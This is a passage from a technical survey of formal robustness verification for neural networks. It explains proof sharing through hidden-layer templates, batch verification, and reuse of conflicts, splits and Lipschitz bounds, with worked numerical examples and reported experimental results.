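The threshold may also be too high to be useful, because it has to hold for meaningless inputs as well as photographs. Suppose most real photographs have margins between 2 and 6, but one image of noise has a margin of 9 and a neighbour with a different class. Then τ must be at least 9, and the proof certifies none of those photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found unrecognisable images that networks classify confidently, which suggests that this could easily happen. Local verification avoids the problem because it covers only the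 region around the photograph.

### Knowledge continuity

Knowledge continuity, the average that Sun and colleagues proposed for networks without a finite Lipschitz constant, divides the difference in loss between two inputs by the distance between their activations at a chosen layer. It could apply to sentences, since it doesn't need a distance between the inputs themselves. Sun and colleagues state a guarantee for inputs whose activations lie within δ of those of a reference set S. If the average ratio is below c, the share of these inputs whose loss differs from that of a random input by more than η, on average, is supposed to be at most

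cδ / (η(1 − P(S))),

where P(S) is the probability that a random input belongs to S.

A small example contradicts this bound. Suppose one input in a thousand belongs to a tight cluster that the network misclassifies with a loss of 10. All other inputs have a loss of 0, get a different class from the cluster, and have activations 125 away from it. The ratio is 10/125 = 0.08 for a pair with one input in the cluster and one outside, and 0 for all other pairs, so c = 0.1 is large enough. If S is half of the cluster, δ = 1 and η = 5, the bound is about 2%. But the only inputs within 1 of S are in the cluster, and the loss of each differs from that of a random input by almost 10 on average, so the true share is 100%.

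The error is in the step that estimates how many inputs lie near S. For a very small S, the proof's estimate is close to 100%, whereas the share in the example is 0.1%. The definition does imply a weaker statement, by Markov's inequality. Among random pairs with different predictions, at most a share of cδ/η are both closer than δ and more than η apart in loss. Close pairs may be a tiny share of all random pairs, so this bound allows every close pair to differ greatly in loss.

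Reducing the average during training seems to make language models more robust in practice. For BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, it raised accuracy on film reviews altered by an automatic word-substitution attack from 47.9% to 75.1%. But even a correct bound on the average would only limit how often errors occur across many inputs, as would a low-compute certificate calibrated on a sample of verified inputs. The user would still need a proof for B, so transfer would still be necessary.

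## Reusing a proof through regions stored at a hidden layer

A certificate for photograph A seldom covers photograph B, because their pixels usually differ by far more than the certified radius. But in proving the result for A, the verifier also finds a region of activation vectors at each hidden layer from which the remaining layers always give the right class. B's activation vectors may lie in one of those regions even if B's pixels are far from A's.

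Fischer and colleagues turned this into a method they call proof sharing, in which the verifier stores such regions and checks new queries against them.

### How a stored region proves a new query

Fischer and colleagues' name for a stored region is a template. A template has to meet one condition: the suffix must give the required class for every activation vector in it. To answer a query about the input region around B, the verifier does the following:

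1. It runs the network on B to find the predicted class, and selects the templates for that class.
2. It passes the input region through the prefix, as in any other proof. The result is an abstract state S at layer k.
3. It checks whether S lies inside one of the templates. This containment is called subsumption.
4. If S lies inside a template, the query is true and the verifier stops.
5. If not, the verifier passes S through the suffix, as it would have done without templates.

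To see that this is sound, let z be any input in the region around B. The prefix calculation is sound, so z's activation vector lies in S, and therefore in the template, which contains S. The suffix gives the required class for everything in the template, so the network gives that class to z.

Fischer and colleagues state this as a theorem that requires the verifier to be sound and the suffix to be safe on every template. A template can come from any source, such as a proof about A, a thousand other images or a guess, as long as the verifier then proves that the suffix is safe on it.

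The method therefore never assumes that A and B are similar. Similarity affects only the chance that S will fit.

In step 5, the verifier continues from S itself, so it can still prove everything it could have proved without templates. A second theorem confirms this for verifiers whose bounds at each layer depend only on earlier layers, as they did in all the verifiers Fischer and colleagues used. Other verifiers can avoid losing proofs by starting again from the input after a failed check, but this takes longer.

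### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0)

margin = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1

The prefix computes h₁ and h₂, and the suffix computes the margin. The network predicts "cat" when the margin is positive.

Let A be the input (1, 1), and let each value change by up to 0.2. Then x₁ + x₂ stays between 1.6 and 2.4, and x₁ − x₂ − 1 stays between −1.4 and −0.6, so h₂ is always 0. The lowest margin is 1.6 − 0 − 1 = 0.6, which proves that the whole region is classified as "cat". The verifier stores the box 1.6 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2.4, h₂ = 0 as a template.

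It could also store a wider box. If h₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.25, the lowest margin is 1.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, which is still positive. The table shows the results for four new queries, each with a radius of 0.1.

| Centre of the query | h₁ | h₂ | Fits A's template | Fits the wider template | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (1.4, 0.6) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| C = (1.5, 0.5) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.2 | No | Yes | 0.6 |
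| D = (1.7, 0.3) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | No | No | −0.2 |
| E = (1.5, 1.5) | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0 | No | No | 1.8 |

The regions around A and B do not overlap, since x₁ is at most 1.2 in one and at least 1.3 in the other. The template still proves the query about B because the prefix maps both regions to overlapping values of h₁ and h₂.

No certificate based on distance from A could cover C. C is 0.5 away from A, and A's certified radius must be smaller than 0.5 because the margin falls to zero at (0.5, 0.5), which is also 0.5 away. The wider template covers C's entire region because it doesn't have to extend equally in every direction from A.

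D shows why the check is necessary. At D, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0.4, so the margin is 0.2 and the network predicts "cat", as it does for A. But the margin at (1.8, 0.2) is −0.2, so it would be wrong to copy A's certificate to D just because they share a class. That point's activation vector lies in D's abstract state, so no valid template could contain the state.

E fails the check because its values of h₁ are larger than those in the templates. The verifier falls back on the suffix and immediately finds a lowest margin of 1.8, so the region is very safe. A failed check is therefore not evidence that the network is not robust around the new input.

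### Why the templates are boxes

A template saves time only if checking it takes much less work than finishing the proof. If the template is a box, the verifier compares a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so a layer of 100 neurons needs 200 comparisons per template.

The abstract state S can have a more complicated shape. Fischer and colleagues use zonotopes, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. The smallest box around a zonotope is easy to find, because its half-width for each neuron is the sum of the absolute values of that neuron's coefficients. For example, if a neuron's value is 2 + 0.3e₁ − 0.1e₂, the value lies within 0.4 of 2. The zonotope fits inside a box template exactly when this smallest box does.

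If the template were also a zonotope, the verifier would generally have to list its corners or faces, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For templates bounded by more general flat surfaces, the check becomes a linear program, which is feasible in theory, but Fischer and colleagues considered it too slow to be worthwhile.

Boxes include combinations of values that no input produces. In the small network, a query F around (1.7, 0.5) with a radius of 0.1 has an abstract state with h₁ from 2.0 to 2.4 and h₂ from 0 to 0.4. The lowest margin over that state is 0.2, so the query is true. The smallest box around the states of A and F contains the corner h₁ = 1.6, h₂ = 0.4, where the margin is −0.2. Neither input region produces that corner, but including it makes the joint box useless as a template.

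### Many queries about one image

Most of Fischer and colleagues' experiments reuse proofs between different queries about the same image. In one set, an attacker can change the pixels in any one 2 × 2 square to any values. A 28 × 28 MNIST image contains 729 such squares, and each needs its own query.

To make a template for the image, the verifier first searches for the largest ε at which it can prove that changing every pixel by up to ε is safe. It then takes the abstract state from that proof, draws the smallest box around it, and rescales the box to the largest size at which it can still verify the suffix. The search is approximate because this verifier sometimes fails at one ε and succeeds at a larger one. The approximation affects only the template's size, because the verifier checks the final box before using it.

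On an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at layer 2 and another at layer 3 matched 94.1% of the patch queries. The average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds, including the time to make the templates. Four templates per layer matched 95.0%, but the time rose to 3.49 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, the templates matched only 33.7% of queries, partly because the verifier could prove only 42.2% of them for this network. The templates therefore matched about 80% of the provable queries, compared with 97% on MNIST.

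Fischer and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, which change a digit's pixels a great deal. They divided the range into 200 queries and built templates around rotated copies of the image. A single template matched 38.0% of the queries and three matched 58.5%, and the time fell from 11.8 to 8.3 seconds. These templates came from the image under test, so the experiment doesn't show that one person's handwritten 4 can help verify another's.

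Rescaling cannot widen an interval of width zero. In the small network, A's template has h₂ = 0, so no rescaled version of it can contain C. More generally, a template needs some width in every neuron whose value the new query can change.

This is a particular problem for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. A change in one corner of the image may take several layers to affect neurons elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues expect sharing to be hard in such networks until the later layers, which combine information from larger parts of the image.

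### Building templates for images not yet seen

In an appendix, Fischer and colleagues directly test reuse between different images by building templates from MNIST's training images and applying them to its test images. They aim to find a limited number of templates that contain the abstract states of as many future queries as possible, assuming that training and test images come from the same source. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible, so they approximate it separately for each digit class and each layer.

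The procedure first runs the verifier on the region around every training image. It keeps the regions that the verifier can verify and records their abstract states at the chosen layer. It then groups the states into clusters of about 50.

The measure of closeness used for clustering is unusual. For two states, the procedure draws the smallest box around both and uses an exact verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, to find the lowest margin m in the box. It sets the distance between the states to

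exp(−m).

In the small network, the joint box for A and B has a lowest margin of 0.6, so their distance is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. For A and F, the lowest margin is −0.2 and the distance is about 1.22. Two states are therefore close if the verifier can safely cover them with one box. The formula does not use people's judgement of the images or the distance between their pixels. To save time, the procedure computes this distance only for states whose centres are close in Euclidean distance and treats all other pairs as far apart.

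Next, the procedure draws a box around each cluster and keeps the box if the exact verifier can prove that the suffix is safe on it. It then tries to merge the boxes in pairs, starting with those whose centres are closest. A merged box replaces the original two if the verifier can prove that the suffix is safe on it.

Merging can produce templates that rescaling cannot. Suppose the small network's training data include an input at (1.525, 0.475). With a radius of 0.1, its abstract state has h₁ from 1.8 to 2.2 and h₂ from 0 to 0.25. The smallest box containing both this state and A's is the wider template in the example, which covers the new input C.

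Some boxes, such as the joint box for A and F, fail because of a small unsafe corner. The procedure can cut off such a corner by adding a linear condition that every activation vector in the template must meet. For A and F, the condition h₂ ≤ h₁ − 1.6 removes the unsafe corner but keeps both abstract states, and the lowest margin in the remaining region is 0.2.

Fischer and colleagues choose the cuts automatically. When the exact verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure places a boundary between it and the training states, perpendicular to the line from the box's centre to the counterexample. This direction isn't always ideal. In the example, a cut in this direction would leave some unsafe vectors in the box, so the procedure would need at least one more. The procedure allows up to 30 cuts per box.

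When no more boxes can merge, the procedure keeps the templates that contain the most training states, up to 25 per class and layer. An optional expansion step widens each template by 5% in every neuron, up to ten times, as long as the exact verifier can still prove the widened template. Expanded templates can contain test images whose activations lie slightly outside the range found in training.

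All this happens before the first test query, so the procedure can use a slow, exact verifier. In principle, templates verified this way could help prove queries that the faster zonotope verifier cannot, because zonotopes lose precision in the suffix. But Fischer and colleagues observed no increase in the number of proofs.

### Results on unseen digits

The network had five layers of 100 neurons and an accuracy of 94%. It was trained for robustness using a verifier's bounds. The table gives the share of test regions that fell inside a template and the time to verify the whole test set. Each pixel could change by up to the stated radius on a scale from 0 to 1.

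| Templates, up to 25 per class and layer | Matched at 0.05 | Time at 0.05 | Matched at 0.1 | Time at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 292 s | | 292 s |
| Boxes at layer 3 | 28.4% | 260 s | 19.4% | 272 s |
| Boxes at layer 4 | 57.6% | 258 s | 45.8% | 268 s |
| Boxes at both layers | 59.2% | 243 s | 47.4% | 258 s |
| Expanded boxes at both layers | 60.6% | 241 s | 49.2% | 258 s |
| Boxes with cuts at both layers | 64.3% | 246 s | 52.9% | 263 s |

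Combining cuts with expansion gave the highest match rates, 65.2% at a radius of 0.05 and 54.5% at 0.1. The verifier could certify about 93% of test images at the larger radius, so nearly 60% of the certifiable ones matched. Even one box per class and layer, without cuts or expansion, matched 20.7% of test regions at the smaller radius.

Matches on this scale would be impossible if reuse depended on overlapping input regions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) measures how far each MNIST test image is from its nearest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair differed by 0.33 in at least one pixel, and most of the others by much more, so regions with a radius of 0.1 around two test images never overlap. The templates came from training images, for which there is no such figure here, but there is no obvious reason for them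 to lie much closer to the test images.

The savings in time were much smaller than the match rates. The best result reduced the total from 292 to 241 seconds, or 17%. A match at layer 3 or 4 of a five-layer network comes after the verifier has done most of its computation. Cuts raised the match rate but not the speed, because each one adds a calculation to every check. The times also exclude template construction, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen put at several hours.

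This is good evidence that work done for some images can be used to prove results about others, but it is weaker evidence about similarity of meaning. The procedure used only the class labels and did not pair each test image with a similar training image. Handwritten digits of one class also look much alike. A matched 7 may have fallen inside a template built from 7s in the same style, or inside one broad enough to hold most 7s.

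The evidence also comes almost entirely from this one small, robustly trained network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) compared match rates across many more networks, but they used each template only for queries about the image it came from and left reuse between images to future work. The appendix's results may not extend to photographs of cats, because two cat photographs can differ far more than two 7s do.

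### Joining the proofs instead of storing them

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen criticize stored templates for taking hours to build, working only with incomplete verifiers, and relying on future images to have activations like those of the training images.

The objection about incomplete verifiers applies more to the existing implementation than to the idea, because the soundness theorem would still hold if a complete verifier took over after every failed check. The method also relies on similar activations, but dissimilar ones reduce only the computation it saves, because a query with unfamiliar activations doesn't match a stored region.

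Their own tool, BaVerLy, takes a set of images that all need verifying and groups those of the same class that activate similar sets of neurons. It analyses each image's region separately up to a chosen layer, then verifies the whole group as one problem from that layer on. It does not store anything for future images.

The tool requires the activation vector to lie in the box of one of the images, because a single box around the group can contain false counterexamples like the corner between A and F. A variable records which image's box is used. If the solver finds a counterexample, this variable identifies the image involved, and BaVerLy verifies that image separately and continues with the rest of the group.

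On MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one at a time, and up to 4.1 times. This speedup is larger than the one templates achieved on unseen digits, but the two aren't directly comparable because BaVerLy is a complete verifier and its baseline is much slower.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tried grouping images at the input layer, using standard measures of visual similarity. The joint proofs then took a long time and failed for most regions. Two images that look alike can have too many other images between them, some of which the network misclassifies.

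### Why more queries match at later layers

Fischer and colleagues conjectured that subsumption occurs because the activations of similar inputs move closer together with depth (the semantic explanation) and because abstract states become less precise.

A single neuron shows how either effect could produce a match. Suppose the template's interval has midpoint a and half-width w, and the new query's interval has midpoint b and half-width v. The query's interval lies inside the template's exactly when

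|a − b| + v ≤ w.

If the midpoints are 1 apart, w = 1.5 and v = 0.8, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1.5, so the interval doesn't fit. If the midpoints move to within 0.5 of each other, the left side falls to at most 1.3 and the interval fits. It also fits if the midpoints stay 1 apart but imprecision doubles both widths, because the left side is then 2.6 and the right side is 3. Counting matches can't distinguish between the last two cases.

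But imprecision doesn't always help. If the two intervals have the same width, they must still have the same midpoint after both are doubled. If the query's interval is wider, doubling makes the fit worse. Imprecision also makes templates harder to obtain, because the verifier has to prove that the suffix is safe on a larger box.

The main evidence for the conjecture comes from a smaller experiment on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. Fischer and colleagues took 1,000 images and tested whether the abstract state for a random 2 × 2 patch lay inside the state for a small change to every pixel. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, this held for 61.4% of patches at layer 1 and 82.7% at layer 5. With a limit of 0.2, the shares were 62.9% and 86.6%.

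A simpler explanation for the matches at layer 1 is that changing four pixels completely often moves a neuron less than changing all 784 slightly. If a neuron weighted every pixel equally, and pixel values had no limits, the patch could move it by at most 4 units and the small changes by at most 78.4. Accumulated imprecision cannot explain these matches, because each pixel enters a first-layer neuron's sum only once, so the interval computed for that neuron is exactly the range it can take. Most of the matches in this experiment may therefore have little to do with either conjectured effect, and the two effects are needed only to explain the rise after layer 1.

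The results on unseen digits are more relevant to the semantic explanation, because the queries and templates came from different images. The match rate roughly doubled between layers 3 and 4, which both explanations predict. But the procedure builds each layer's templates separately and enlarges them until the suffix fails, so the size of the templates may have changed along with the activations.

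BaVerLy's results give the semantic explanation some support. Looser bounds make a complete verifier slower, so imprecision is unlikely to explain BaVerLy's gains. But BaVerLy groups images by which neurons they switch on, so its success doesn't show that images with similar meanings generally have similar activations. Das and colleagues give the same semantic explanation for their own results but don't test it separately from other causes.

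An experiment could separate the two effects by varying one while holding the other fixed. It would use three sets of image pairs: digits that people judge very similar, digits of the same class written in different styles, and digits of different classes. One image in each pair would get a region of radius 0.1 and the other a region of radius 0.05. At every layer, the experimenter would test whether the smaller region's box lay inside the larger region's.

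The experimenter would do this twice, once with ordinary interval bounds and once with the exact range of each neuron. Finding an exact range takes two optimisation problems per neuron, which should be feasible for a network of 500 neurons. The possible outcomes would have different explanations:

- If imprecision is responsible, the rise in matches with depth should largely disappear when the bounds are exact.
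- If similar meanings are responsible, the rise should remain with exact bounds and be steepest for the pairs that people judge most similar.
- If pairs written in different styles match just as often as very similar ones, the network is bringing whole classes together, and closer similarity adds nothing.

The cause of a match does not affect whether the reused proof is correct, but it affects how useful templates are likely to be in future. If most matches depend on imprecise bounds, verifiers with tighter bounds will find fewer matches. If most depend on similarity in meaning, templates should keep working with better verifiers, and a user could predict which new images will match by measuring how close their activations are to those behind the templates.

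## When proof reuse saves work and when it does not

Fischer and colleagues' templates matched about 60% of the queries about unseen digits but saved at most 17% of the time. A formula from Das and colleagues explains the gap. It gives the speed-up S, which is the time to verify a set of queries without templates divided by the time with them:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

- L is the number of layers and ν is the time the verifier spends on each, so a full proof takes Lν.
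- The network has m templates at layer k, and they serve r queries.
- λ is the time needed to make one template, measured in full proofs. Spread over all the queries, this adds λm/r to each.
- η is the time needed to compare a query with one template, so ηm/(Lν) is the comparison time as a share of a full proof.
- ρ is the match rate, the share of queries that fit inside a template. Each match saves the work after layer k, which is (L − k)/L of a proof.

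Suppose a seven-layer network has one template at layer 3. The template takes as long to make as 20 proofs and is used for 1,000 queries, and each comparison takes 3% as long as a proof. The overhead per query is therefore 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 of a proof's time. A match skips the last four layers, which saves 4/7 of that time. If 94% of queries match, the speed-up is 1/(1.05 − 0.94 × 4/7), or about 1.95. If none match, it is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so the template makes verification slower. The break-even match rate is 0.05 × 7/4, or about 9%.

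A high match rate doesn't guarantee a saving. If the same template were used for only 30 queries, the overhead would be about 0.70 and the speed-up 0.86, even if 94% of the queries matched. If it were used for 1,000 queries but placed at layer 6, the speed-up would be only 1.10 even if every query matched, because there would be only one layer left to skip.

The formula fits Fischer and colleagues' results on unseen digits well. In their five-layer network, templates at layer 3 matched 28.4% of queries at a radius of 0.05, and each match skipped two-fifths of the proof. The formula predicts a saving of 11.4%, and the measured saving was 11.0%. Templates at layer 4 matched another 30.8% of queries and skipped one-fifth of the proof for each. This raises the predicted saving to 17.5%, and the measured saving was 16.8%.

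If building the templates took three hours, a user would have to verify about 220 test sets of the same size before saving any time overall.

### Why a template inherits every instability

Reusing a proof at an early layer saves the most work, but few queries match there. Das and colleagues attribute this to unstable neurons, whose computed intervals before the ReLU contain both negative and positive values.

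If a query's interval for some neuron runs from −1 to 2, any template that contains the query must have an interval at least that wide, so the neuron is unstable in the template too. A template T that covers the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on must therefore include all their unstable neurons:

Unstable(Q₁) ∪ Unstable(Q₂) ∪ … ⊆ Unstable(T).

Suppose 20 queries each have three unstable neurons. The template can have as few as three unstable neurons if the queries all share the same three, but it has at least 60 if no two queries share any. The verifier loses precision at each unstable neuron, so it is much less likely to prove the suffix safe for a template with 60 or more, although it still can if the margin is wide enough.

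A neuron can also be stable in every query and still be unstable in the template. If its interval is 1 to 2 in one query and −2 to −1 in another, the template's interval must run from −2 to 2. Das and colleagues found no such cases, but all their queries involved changes to the same image. Two different photographs are much more likely to put the same neuron in opposite states, so a box that covers both would probably make many more neurons unstable.

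### Jointly stable neurons

Das and colleagues measure how widely instability is scattered by calculating the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a threshold fraction p of the queries.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the verifier has ten queries. One neuron is stable in all ten queries, two are stable in nine, and the last is stable in five. The share of neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries is 100% at p = 0.5, 75% at p = 0.9 and 25% at p = 1. A steep fall like the one from 75% to 25% means that different queries have different unstable neurons, so a template that covers all the queries must include many unstable neurons.

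Das and colleagues compared this measure with match rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they took six networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, each trained differently:

- standard training
- PGD, which trains on attacked images
- SABR, TAPS, CURE and CertifiedPatchDefense (CPD), which use a verifier's bounds in training

The experiments used 100 images per network, with one template for each image at each layer. The main test had 1,000 queries per image, in which 1 to 30 randomly chosen pixels could take any value. Further tests used 2 × 2 patches and, on MNIST, small combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

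At the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries matched. Both measures were higher in later layers. Networks trained with a verifier's bounds generally had higher match rates than the standard and PGD networks, which had the lowest rates in the early layers on MNIST and in every layer on CIFAR-10. Rates also varied a lot among the bound-trained networks. At layer 2 on MNIST, about 80% of queries matched for TAPS and less than 60% for CPD.

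There were exceptions in both directions. The standard and PGD networks on CIFAR-10 had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers, but few queries matched a template. Stability only determines which side of zero a neuron's interval lies on, while a match requires the query's interval to fit inside the template's. For example, a query's interval of 4 to 5 doesn't fit inside a template's interval of 2 to 3, even though the neuron is on in both.

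The CURE network on MNIST had the opposite result. Its share of jointly stable neurons dropped at the strictest thresholds, but 60% to 80% of queries still matched from layer 2 onwards. A template can leave out the few queries with unusual instabilities and still save time on the rest.

The measure counts a neuron as stable whether it is on or off, so it would overstate how well a single box could cover two different images that put the neuron in opposite states. Counting only neurons that are stable in the same state for both images would fix this.

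### Choosing templates by trial

Earlier work placed templates at fixed layers, usually 2 and 3. FastCert, a tool by Das and colleagues, chooses the layers and templates by testing them before the main run. For every layer where a saving is possible, it builds sets of one, two and four templates, tries each set on 200 sample queries, and compares the match rate with the break-even rate from the formula. It keeps the best set at each layer that passes, or uses no templates if none do.

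They tested FastCert on queries from two tools, Calzone and CoVerD, which try to prove that changing any three pixels leaves the class unchanged. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so the tools query larger sets, sometimes of 100 pixels or more. One proof about 100 pixels covers all 161,700 sets of three among them. They ran 75,000 queries on each network for each of ten images. The table shows some results for Calzone's queries with a zonotope verifier. A speed below 1 means that templates slowed verification.

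| Network | Matched, fixed layers | Matched, FastCert | Speed, fixed layers | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large CPD | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional CPD | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Choosing the layers well raised the match rate of the MNIST PGD network from 0.5% to 88.7%, but verification was only 17% faster than without templates. This suggests that most of the matches came in late layers, where little of the proof was left.

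FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46 of the 48 combinations of network, verifier and query generator. Averaged over all 48 results, it was 1.13 times as fast, although Das and colleagues give 1.3 in an abstract on a University of Colorado page. Compared with using no templates, FastCert was about 1.24 times as fast on average, and fixed templates were about 1.09 times as fast.

Fixed templates slowed verification by up to 14%. Where they matched nothing, verification ran at 0.86 to 0.92 times its speed without templates, which implies an overhead of 0.09 to 0.16, well above the 0.05 in the earlier example. At that overhead, templates at layer 3 of a seven-layer network would need a match rate of 15% to 29% to break even. Where reuse didn't help, FastCert reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. Its trial run is short compared with the time needed to verify 75,000 queries,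 but it would take far too long for only a few.

Das and colleagues list three limitations. They tested only incomplete verifiers, assumed in their formula that every layer takes the same time, and used groups of queries that each concerned a single image. They also left SABR and TAPS networks out of the speed tests because the verifiers could prove too few of the queries. They left out DeepPoly, a linear-bound method, because it was about eight times slower than zonotopes in one test. The evidence therefore covers boxes and zonotopes but not the tighter linear bounds that leading verifiers use.

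The results are only indirect evidence about transfer between similar inputs. Two queries about the same image have regions with the same centre and differ only in which pixels can change, whereas two photographs of a cat may differ in nearly every pixel. The formula still applies to different photographs, but the match rate has to be measured on them. FastCert's trial could measure it by building templates from some photographs and testing them on regions around 200 others.

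### Conflicts hold only inside the old region

A branch-and-bound verifier, which considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, could also store the combinations it rules out. For example, it may find that no input in the region gives a wrong class when neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record such combinations, called conflicts, and use them in later queries. If a later search reaches a case with neuron 3 on, the verifier can immediately conclude that neuron 8 must be on as well.

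Reusing combinations that an earlier search ruled out is sound if the new query refines the old one, meaning that both concern the same network, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so the ruled-out combinations cannot contain one.

Reusing a conflict without checking that it still holds can lead to a false proof, as the small network from the discussion of templates shows. In the region around input A, the second neuron is never on, so "second neuron on" is a conflict. In the region around input D, which contains a counterexample, that neuron is always on. A verifier that reused A's conflict for D would discard the only case that can occur and wrongly report the region as proved. With a template, the containment check would have failed for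 D, preventing the error.

Cheng and Yan (2020) note a similar problem in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*. Integer-programming solvers add extra constraints, called cuts, to speed up their search, and these cuts may become invalid when the input region grows.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested reusing conflicts on three tasks. In one, a verifier tries a series of radii to find the largest safe radius around an MNIST image, and each query can reuse conflicts only from larger radii. Reuse was 1.35 times as fast as starting afresh and solved 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 without reuse.

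The largest speedup, 1.92 times, came from a spacecraft-docking problem in which the verifier splits a difficult region into smaller ones that inherit its conflicts. Inherited conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a neuron's state only 1.7 times per task on average, so the gain presumably depends on a few large savings. In the third task, which looks for a small set of input features sufficient to determine the prediction, conflicts reduced the average set size only from 848.5 to 844.2.

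A second photograph almost never meets the refinement condition, because its region would have to lie inside the first photograph's. If it does, and the verifier has already proved the first query, that proof also covers the smaller region, so reusing conflicts saves no work. Reusing them helps only when the query on the larger region timed out or had a counterexample.

A verifier could instead start with one region containing both photographs' regions, then reuse the conflicts it finds there when verifying each smaller region. This would be sound even if the larger region contained counterexamples. But for two ordinary photographs, the larger region would be so big that most neurons would probably be unstable, and the verifier might find few useful conflicts.

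### A list of cases can serve any input

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse the list of cases at which a search ended. Suppose a verifier proves a query by considering three cases:

- neuron 13 on
- neuron 13 off and neuron 11 on
- neuron 13 off and neuron 11 off

For the next query, the verifier starts from these three cases and computes new bounds for each. It splits any case it still can't prove.

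The three cases in the list cover every possible input, so the list assumes nothing about the input region. The verifier also proves each case again for the new region. Reusing the list is therefore sound for any second photograph, even if the region grows or moves elsewhere. Reuse saves only the work of finding useful splits.

De Palma and colleagues use the method to find which pixels of one image can change without altering its class. Each query usually allows only one or a few more pixels to change, so the same splits often remain useful. They report that reuse generally speeds up verification but can slow it down when the list of splits gets too long, so they discard long lists. When they test pixels one at a time, they also discard a list after a timeout, because reusing it would probably cause another.

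The old splits would help with a different photograph only if they involved neurons that were also unstable and important for that photograph. If neuron 13 is always on around B, two of the three cases are impossible. The verifier loses little time on them if it detects this, but the old splits save it no work. Paraphrases or photographs with similar activation patterns seem the best candidates for reuse, though De Palma and colleagues tested neither.

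### Inputs that change gradually

Successive video frames usually differ less than separate photographs do. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, reuse verification work from one moment to the next in three ways.

One way to reuse a proof is to keep the previous division of the input region into smaller parts and recompute bounds only for parts that now include new points. This is sound for any new region that the parts still cover, but it saves little work if the old division suits the new input badly.

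Another way to reuse a proof is to verify a larger region than necessary in advance. Later regions that fall inside it need no new proof, just as a certified radius covers smaller regions around nearby inputs.

The last way uses a Lipschitz constant L. The old proof carries over if no new input is farther from the old region than

(smallest distance from the computed outputs to the edge of the allowed range) / L.

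In Wei and Liu's example, inputs between −5 and −1 give outputs between 2 and 10, the allowed output range is −2 to 12, and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The outputs can move by up to 2 and stay within the allowed range, so the inputs can move by up to 1. If the input range expands to −6 through −1, the old proof still covers it.

These methods worked well on a small network that predicts human movement from nine numbers, in a test that moved one input limit by 0.001 at each step. Reusing the division and the Lipschitz bound cut the average time from 11.2 to 1.4 seconds without reducing the share of the input region that the verifier could prove. Adding enlarged regions cut the time to 0.95 seconds, but the proved share fell from 99.9% to 97.0%. The "up to 100×" speedup in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, in which only the network's last layer changed.

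The image test was less successful. As a picture darkened by 1/256 per step, reusing the division reduced the time from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds. Wei and Liu could not demonstrate the other two methods, which require an earlier proof, because the classifier kept failing on parts of the region. Both methods also need the new region to lie inside or very near the old one, so neither would work for a second photograph taken from a new angle.

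### Input ranges that grow

Cheng and Yan start from a proof that stores a region of activation vectors at every layer. When the set of inputs grows, they check whether the larger set's activations still fall inside the stored region at some layer. If they do, the rest of the old proof applies. Templates use the same containment condition, so a second photograph can meet it even if its pixels are far from the first one's.

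Their method can also reuse a proof after an initial check fails, by running a more precise one. In their example, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 can now go up to 1.1. The stored region allows a neuron in the second layer to reach 12, but interval propagation now gives an upper limit of 12.4, so the check fails. An exact calculation over those two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still holds. For a new photograph, this would be worthwhile if the exact calculation for the first few layers took less time than finishing the ordinary proof.

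Cheng and Yan tested the method on a network that steers a one-tenth-scale model car. In four cases, checking the larger input range took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. These savings are much larger than those from templates, but the new range was only slightly larger than the old one. The proofs also covered only the layers after the convolutions, so they do not show how far the pixels of a camera image could change before its activations left the verified range.

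### Reuse when the network changes

Developers often simplify a trained network by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). Either change invalidates an old proof. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that carries templates over from the original network to the simplified one.

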